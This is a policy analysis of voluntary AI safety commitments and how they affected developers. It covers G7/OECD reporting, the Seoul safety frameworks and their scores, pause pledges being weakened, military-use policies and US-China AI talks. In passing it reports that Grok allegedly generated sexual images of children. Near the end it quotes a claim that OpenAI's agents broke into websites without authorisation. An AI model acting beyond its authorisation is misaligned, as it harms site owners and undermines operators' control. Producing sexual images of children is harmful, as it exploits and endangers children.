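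The questions were partly at fault, since many asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. The reports are also hard to compare. Thirteen covered company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. They ranged in length from 9 pages to 60, with Microsoft's the longest. Anthropic wrote 10 pages and OpenAI 30, according to a table compiled by Bogen and colleagues, but length is a poor measure of candour, since some companies mostly linked to documents they had already published. The researchers noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail, although they could have given the most.

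The OECD states that it does not review or verify reports before publishing them. According to its *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants strongly objected to any ranking because it could penalise honesty. This is a fair concern, since a company that admits a weakness would score worse than one that hides it. But without a ranking or an audit, a careful developer has little advantage over a careless one that writes well.

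Some evidence suggests an effect inside companies. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This is plausible, and outsiders would not see such a benefit, but these organisations chose to take part and had reason to speak well of the exercise. Law could instead explain what they disclosed. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, pointed out that the first reports emphasised European legislation as an influence on how companies govern AI.

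Readers can also use the register of reports to check whether companies reported when they promised to. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, Amazon had pledged to join the first round, with reports expected by 15 April 2025. Its report appeared on 31 October.

In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire, aimed partly at small businesses, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). The OECD encouraged them to report by 1 September. By 30 November, only about 20 of them appeared in its register with a 2026 report. Amazon and Mistral were among those missing. Submissions are still open, so these companies are late rather than in breach. Still, more than half of the organisations had not yet kept a pledge that only required them to fill in a form, which is a discouraging sign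 for promises that would reduce a developer's sales.

The number of reports rose to 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again, and Cohere joined them, while Meta and xAI stayed out for a second year. Ten of the 35 came from French organisations, up from none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new version, so the host's recruiting probably explains much of the growth. Most of the new participants are not frontier developers, so the higher total is weak evidence about the companies the code was written to influence.

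G7 leaders were already less interested in the Hiroshima process. Tanner and colleagues observed that the texts adopted at the leaders' June 2026 summit in Évian did not mention it. Reporting continued anyway, because OECD staff were in charge of it and had a schedule. The Bletchley Declaration, by contrast, gave nobody the job of asking developers what they had done.

### The Paris refusals

France hosted the next summit in the Bletchley series in February 2025 and renamed it the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, and discussions of company safety frameworks moved to nearby hotels. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, said the draft summit statement was vague, contained no firm commitments and mentioned Bletchley's aims only in passing.

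Britain and the United States refused to sign. Britain's stated reasons suggest it thought the statement was too weak. A British spokesperson said it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

The American reasons are less certain. Many observers blamed language about diversity and inclusivity, which the Trump administration opposed. The Times reported that the United States had also insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. If so, the United States helped weaken the text before rejecting it.

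Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit better indicates whom the administration wanted to impress. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, as quoted in thezvi's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He also suggested that large companies were asking for safety rules to hold back smaller ones. That message would please American investors, startups and voters who dislike regulation, and the administration gave up almost nothing when it reinforced the message by refusing to sign a European statement.

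The refusal fitted a change of emphasis in the British government, which renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, within days of the summit. The refusal also spared Britain from siding with France against a new American president, although ministers did not give this as a reason.

Some people who wanted stronger safety measures were pleased too. Daniel Eth, for example, wrote that he was proud of both countries for rejecting a statement that ignored biological weapons and loss of control. A refusal is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reasons for it, since a government could reject the same text because it wanted more safety rules or fewer.

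Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against steering the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals. He thought that combining extreme risks with economic growth and social harms would produce weak results on all of them, and that a narrower process for security risks had a better chance of American support. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced another declaration by governments, along with voluntary commitments by companies. Neither led to Britain's early access to frontier models, because OpenAI had already let the institute test GPT-5 in 2025.

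### Developers in signing and refusing countries

If the Paris statement had influenced developers through their governments, companies in countries that signed should have become more careful than those in countries that refused. The available grades show no such pattern. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from AI, grades developers on matters such as risk assessment and governance. In its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published ten months after the summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were well ahead of the rest. All three have their headquarters in the United States or Britain, which had both refused to sign. The next group included two other American companies, xAI and Meta, together with Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba from China, which had signed.

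The same three companies led the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both answer to the same government, so its refusal to sign can't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

The grades depend on the group's own criteria, and the leading companies already had safety teams before the Paris summit, so the comparison can't show that refusing was harmless. But government testing also continued in the countries that refused. In May 2026 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, in addition to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

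## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the companies' safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at the summit that followed Bletchley, the governments of Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks. The companies had until the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This promise was easier to check than the earlier ones because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework by that date.

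The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They came from three continents, whereas the White House commitments came mostly from American companies.

### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each company to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The company also has to assess how close its models are to those thresholds, describe the safeguards it would use, and explain what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

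Suppose a developer decides that its models must not be able to guide an untrained person through making a known biological weapon. If a new model can do this in tests, the developer might train it to refuse such requests and add a filter that blocks dangerous answers. If testers can still get around both, the developer has to withhold the model. The White House commitments contained nothing comparable, but the Seoul text repeats most of them, including red-teaming, protection of model weights and public reports on what models can do.

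Companies keep a lot of discretion. They choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate", and decide themselves whether a model has reached one. The governments appointed nobody to check. The text also allows a company's approach to "evolve" as the science develops, if the company announces the change and explains why. A company could therefore weaken a commitment and argue that it was still complying.

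The promises about sharing information are also loose. Companies agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and to give governments details too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggested that a company could tell its government when a training run will start and end, how much computing power it will use, how capable the model is likely to be and how many weeks evaluators will have to test it. Belfield argued that this would not burden companies much, because they already have the information, although some of it could help competitors. But the commitments don't mention any of these items, so it would be hard to show that a company that shared none of them had broken its word.

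### Who published a framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks which companies have published safety frameworks. It proposed such frameworks in 2023, so it has some stake in their success. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks and twenty signatories, four more than had signed at Seoul. The British government had added names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), three days before the deadline.

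| What the company had published | First sixteen signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A framework before Seoul | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| A framework after Seoul and by the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Magic |
| A final framework after the deadline | xAI | NVIDIA |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai | 01.AI, Minimax |

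Nine of the first sixteen companies met the deadline, xAI had only a draft, and six had no framework for severe risks. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. An earlier version of that page still listed NVIDIA among the companies without a framework. In June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai still had not published one, according to the Future of Life Institute.

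The Midas Project (2025) judged the companies more harshly nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the sixteen had not fulfilled every part of the promise, gave six of them an F, and gave no company more than a B-. If the ten include all seven companies without a finished framework, the Midas Project must also have considered at least three of the nine published frameworks incomplete. Meta's was among those it considered incomplete.

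### What the deadline changed

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. All three companies could keep the main promise by leaving their existing frameworks online. Google may have timed its framework for the summit, but the summit clearly did not prompt the other two.

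The companies that published afterwards provide better evidence of an effect. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, and xAI released a draft on 10 February. This timing is hard to explain without the deadline. European law was also pushing developers towards written risk policies, but its duties for general-purpose models took effect only that August. The Seoul commitments therefore probably caused several large companies to write frameworks they would otherwise have written later or not at all. The evidence that the White House commitments or the Bletchley Declaration affected developers is less clear.

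A comparison with non-signatories is less useful because nearly every Western frontier developer signed. The twelve companies that METR lists as having published frameworks are all signatories. The nearest exception is Magic, a coding startup that published its policy in July 2024, months before the British government listed it as a signatory. Among Chinese developers, Z.ai signed and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, but none of the three has published a framework. Signing a commitment with a deadline was enough to get Amazon to publish one, but not Z.ai or Mistral.

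### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and commitments worded as "will" scored higher than those worded as "may consider". The researchers gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the decisions. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

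The table combines their overall scores with METR's findings on whether each framework includes conditions for halting the deployment or development of a model.

| Company | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
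| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

In Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. Only six of the twelve frameworks, and so only six of the twenty signatories, set conditions for halting both development and deployment. METR recorded only whether such conditions exist, so even a heavily qualified condition counts as a "yes".

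The median score, 18%, is low partly because the benchmark is demanding. The 65 criteria require much more than the Seoul text does, and Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational. They calculated that a company could score 54% by adopting, for each criterion, the best provision any of the twelve companies already had. Companies could therefore have written much stronger frameworks without devising new provisions.

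Some of the gaps concern measures that are in the Seoul text. Under that text, outsiders or the company "should" be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk is tolerable, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

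The frameworks of the three companies that had them before Seoul score 29% on average, and those of the other nine score 16%. The researchers scored revised versions, so some of that gap may have opened after the summit. Still, the gap suggests that the pledge led to the weaker frameworks and that most of the stronger ones came from companies that already had a framework before it.

These scores have two limitations. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores also depend on what companies chose to publish, as do the scores for the White House commitments.

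The Future of Life Institute also looked at conduct for its Summer 2026 index. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Five companies answered its survey. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

For safety frameworks, the experts gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Among the four companies without a published framework, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D-, and Mistral and DeepSeek each received an F. Of these four, only Z.ai and Mistral had signed at Seoul, so in this small comparison, signing without publishing made no visible difference to the grades.

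The two studies rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework contained more explicit commitments, while the institute's experts, who graded newer versions of the frameworks, preferred Google DeepMind's. Both studies put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, and neither rated any framework close to adequate.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risk. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This may be a fair complaint about some of its grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the document it promised.

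### Late documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It did not include a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety.

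In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories wanted the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety results on a fixed schedule. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

The Seoul text leaves room for both positions. Companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but the text sets no date for these reports and does not define deployment. Google's explanation is still weak, because calling a model experimental does not make it less dangerous when the public can already use it.

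The letter had little visible effect on Google's standing. The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C overall in its next index and another C in the summer of 2026. Parliament could impose a much larger penalty by passing a law on the timing of safety reports, but it has not done so.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI's draft of February 2025 applied only to future models, and the company planned to release a revised version within three months. It missed that date too. The final version is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the Seoul deadline, and xAI does not appear to have explained the delay in public.

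In July, between the draft and final versions of its framework, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's abilities in cyber tests exceeded thresholds in the draft. The final framework no longer contained those thresholds. Removing a limit after exceeding it gives outsiders little reason to trust the company's next one, though xAI could reply that it had never formally adopted the draft thresholds.

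xAI weakened other commitments. In the draft, it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version, it "may" give outside experts unredacted documents and "may" notify law enforcement.

The penalty for xAI came almost entirely from campaigners and journalists. The Future of Life Institute lowered the company's overall grade from a D to an F in 2026, although its experts also cited other concerns, including reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children. Governments seemed largely unconcerned. In July 2025, while xAI's safety framework was still overdue, the US Defense Department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

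### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the industry's best-known promise of restraint in its original 2023 policy. It committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic now says it will consider a pause, but its decision will depend partly on what its competitors are doing.

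Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped, less careful developers would continue and set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

This argument has some force. If five developers are about to build equally dangerous models, a pause by one removes only a small part of the danger. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful if it holds when competitors continue development. The change was also less sudden than it looked, because the previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, provided it acknowledged the risk and lobbied the US government to regulate.

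Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments depends on how broadly one reads the clause that lets companies' approaches evolve. If the clause covers only the methods a company uses to keep risks below its thresholds, Anthropic has abandoned a central commitment. If it also covers the promise to withhold a dangerous model, Anthropic complied by explaining the change. The wording supports the second reading, because the clause refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", and the promise is in paragraph IV.

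On this reading, some quieter changes are harder to defend. In version 3 of its framework, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example of how fast AI research would have to accelerate to reach a threshold. It also replaced the names of the councils that oversee decisions with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to deploy. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes or for xAI's. The Seoul text requires companies to explain such changes publicly, and Anthropic, which made the most conspicuous retreat, explained its reasons at length.

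One of the Future of Life Institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still kept its C+ and first place in the overall ranking. This resembles a result from the survey experiments by Levy and colleagues, in which a president who gave a reason for breaking his word escaped most of the penalty.

Critics also could point to few stricter companies. The institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause, in some cases before Anthropic did. These four, along with G42 and Microsoft, are the six companies in the table with conditions for halting both deployment and development. The index does not cover G42 or Microsoft.

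OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other companies' models. It must first announce the change, conclude that the overall risk of severe harm will not increase, and keep its safeguards stronger than the others'. This is reasonable for one company in isolation, but if several companies measure themselves against each other, each reduction lowers the standard for the rest, and all of them can become less careful while following their own rules.

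### From pledge to law

Legislators have since turned parts of the Seoul commitments into law in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). In the EU, the AI Act imposes binding duties, and developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with them.

| Seoul commitment | Where a similar duty appears |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | All three state laws. Signatories of the EU code must give one to the EU's AI Office |
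| Set thresholds for severe risk | SB 53 requires developers to describe theirs. The EU code requires measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached |
| Apply safeguards | All three state laws and the EU code |
| Protect unreleased model weights | SB 53 and the EU code |
| Withhold a model if its risks are too high | The EU code, whose signatories proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable |

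The state laws use nearly the same words for the main duty. A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

The laws also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the Seoul text did not. Developers have 15 days under SB 53 and 72 hours under the RAISE Act. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The EU code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

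Codifying the pledge can bind companies that ignored it. Mistral has never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but because it signed the EU code, it has to give one to European regulators. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but both still have to comply with the Act.

But a law that makes companies follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write vague ones. California can fine a developer that promises to run five named tests before every release and runs only four, but a violation is much harder to prove if the developer promised "appropriate" tests. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, while weakening their pledges to pause. The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped was in its voluntary policy, not in its separate framework for legal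 compliance.

### Whether the pledge prepared the law or delayed it

Supporters of voluntary commitments can argue that the Seoul commitments gave legislators a tested format. By the time California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, so a large developer could hardly claim that writing one was impossible. METR has placed passages from the frameworks alongside SB 53 and the EU code, and the documents cover many of the same topics, including thresholds and the security of model weights.

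Similar wording doesn't prove that the later rules came from Seoul. Three months before the summit, California legislators introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to write safety protocols. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. The EU gave its AI Act final approval on the day of the Seoul announcement. Both efforts began before the pledge, so it probably influenced the details of the later rules more than the decision to make them.

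The case that the pledge delayed legislation is strongest in Britain, which helped to organise the pledge. When the commitments came out, a reporter asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory ones, and it answered that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In 2025, Belfield still referred to a "forthcoming" British bill on frontier AI. In August 2026, the AI minister said only that he did not rule out a law on testing. A government that can point to a voluntary agreement is under less pressure to legislate, but Britain also wanted AI investment and good relations with Washington, and either could explain the delay.

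The pledge doesn't seem to have slowed legislation in California or the EU, since both had binding rules within two years of Seoul. It more plausibly influenced the laws' content, though the American laws adopt only part of it. They require a developer to publish its rules and follow them, but let the developer decide whether those rules should ever stop a release.

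## Statements on military use and between the United States and China

Governments have dealt with military use in statements separate from the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments, which do not cover it. These statements are addressed to armed forces and sometimes to rival governments, not to developers, so any effect on developers would have to be indirect. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all changed or defended their rules on military customers in the same years, and the reasons they gave are some evidence of whether the statements mattered.

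### The Political Declaration

The US State Department proposed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final version that November. According to the text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, armed forces should use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control".

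Under the Declaration's ten measures, endorsing states should, among other things, have lawyers review new weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, and train operators not to trust a machine's output too readily. They should also test each system for a defined use and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, reported 47 endorsers later that month. The number had reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted the endorsers' first plenary meeting, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Neither China nor Russia had joined.

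Endorsing the Declaration required little of the United States, which had updated its own directive on autonomous weapons shortly before proposing it. The February draft included a provision that states should keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the final version did not.

AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* classifies the document as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector. The declaration could still affect developers that supply armies. An army that wants auditable systems needs test records from their developers, and it can refuse to buy from a company that won't provide them. But the army would have to write this requirement into a contract, and the company would then be complying with the contract rather than the declaration.

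### The summits on military AI

The United States launched the Declaration in The Hague, at the first of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced its own nonbinding document. The figures for the first two come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, and the third is the number of countries listed in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

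| Summit | Document | Endorsing countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn, excludes China from the countries that endorsed the two earlier documents, but the Dutch government listed China as endorsing the first. Reuters also reported that only 35 of the 85 countries in A Coruña signed during the summit. The Spanish ministry's later list includes ten more.

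The A Coruña document contains 20 principles. Signatories affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They also agree to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so a government can withhold almost anything and still comply.

RSIS noted that this was the first of the three documents that neither the United States nor China supported, and doubted whether there would be a fourth summit. The two refusals matter more to developers than the fall in total endorsements, because most frontier developers are based in those two countries. Mistral in France and Google DeepMind in London are among the few whose host governments endorsed the latest document.

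### How three developers changed their rules

On 10 January 2024, two months after the State Department published the final Declaration, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models from its usage policy. It kept a ban on using them to develop weapons or harm people. The company said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, on defences against drones, and in June 2025 the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

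The Declaration asks armed forces to use AI responsibly, which assumes that they will use it, so OpenAI's change was consistent with the Declaration. A government-backed standard might make it easier for a company to defend military work to its staff, but OpenAI did not justify the change that way. Its contracts and partnerships in the following eighteen months are a simpler explanation.

Google pledged in 2018 not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. On 4 February 2025 it removed both pledges. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together to support national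 security, among other aims.

Google's pledge had lasted almost seven years without legal force. Staff had obtained it by threatening to leave and embarrassing the company in public, and it probably weakened as that pressure faded and competitors took on defence work. The United States had endorsed the Declaration and two REAIM documents by 2025, but none of them called for companies to stay out of weapons, so Google's retreat did not conflict with them.

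### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department in 2026 is the clearest evidence of what influences a developer's military policy. The department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic allowed most military uses of Claude, but not mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

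In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic would not remove its two exclusions, and Hegseth gave it until 27 February to agree. The day before the deadline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

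On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose the military to sabotage or spying. Anthropic sued in March. In the first rulings, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

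Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI's published terms allow the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The terms cite the department's directive on autonomous weapons for this limit, which is older than the Declaration. The directive is more useful to cite in a contract because the department has to follow it but could ignore the Declaration without breaking any rule.

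Three weeks earlier, the A Coruña summit had produced a document affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, which was close to one of the two points in dispute. But the United States had not endorsed it, and Amodei did not rely on it or on the Declaration. An earlier American endorsement would also have helped him little, because the Declaration requires oversight by senior officials and rigorous testing but does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

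The government penalised Anthropic for keeping to its stated limits, whereas an audience cost is a penalty for breaking a public commitment. The refusal is therefore a costly signal that Anthropic cared about the limits, since an indifferent company would have dropped them and kept the contract. The refusal may also have won Anthropic some customers and recruits, so its net cost is uncertain.

Three days before the deadline, Anthropic had cited competition when it weakened its promise to pause. The same argument applied to the two exclusions, because a competitor was ready to take over the military work and promptly did. Anthropic kept the exclusions anyway, so it did not treat competition as a sufficient reason to give up every limit. The exclusions were narrow and concerned a use that a customer was already demanding, while the pause concerned dangers that the company might encounter later.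 Either difference could explain the decision, as could conviction among its leaders and staff.

All three companies changed or defended their policies when they had a contract to win or lose, and the Defense Department applied the strongest pressure. No public evidence shows that the declarations on military AI influenced any of the three decisions, although officials who had negotiated the Declaration may have shaped the department's requirements in ways that nobody has described.

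### One dialogue with two names

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States had published the same policy for its own forces in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. The statement contained no means of verification and no requests or requirements for developers.

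Under Trump, the two governments began to discuss AI through their trade negotiators. China's commerce ministry announced a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, held during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

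| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

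The two versions contain nearly the same promises. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, reported that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported. Americans could read that Trump had persuaded Xi to rename the technology, while the Chinese government kept its own term and avoided contradicting him.

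The constraint in the two-audience model is weaker when governments issue separate texts, because each can adjust its version for its own public. In September the two versions differed little except in the name. They agreed on what the dialogue would do, which is good evidence that officials had negotiated this.

The account of Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is less reliable. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.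 In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI in general to remain under human control.

Even in Bessent's version, the agreement is hard to break. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, raised the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval were enough, a human could authorise a campaign and leave every later decision to software. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

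Trump also told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI but had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. He meanwhile told a different audience that he opposed regulation. Euronews published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

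The two sides had set the November exchange for the 27th, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but whether it took place remains unconfirmed. The presidents' conversation on 19 November arguably fits the White House's wording, but it was not a working session between the officials responsible for the dialogue.

### The case for talking anyway

Defenders of these statements can reasonably say that the statements were never mainly intended to change developers' behaviour. The Declaration's endorsers set up three working groups, which give officers and officials from different countries a reason to compare how they test and supervise military systems. If they learn what the others consider normal, they may be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. However, most participants are countries that already cooperate, and the risk of such a mistake is greater between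 rivals.

The argument for a channel between Washington and Beijing is that the two governments should develop a habit of talking before they need it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, make this case in *Before the first AI crisis*. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the AFP report, gave an example. OpenAI's agents had broken into websites without authorisation in 2026. If similar agents entered sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how the United States would convince China that it was not attacking.

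A channel helps only if both sides answer calls, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the agreement's value depends on what counts as an incident and who staffs each end of the channel, neither of which the September texts specify.

The dialogue could eventually affect developers. Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American officials might then ask developers to adopt some of these practices, but they would need a law or a contract to require this.

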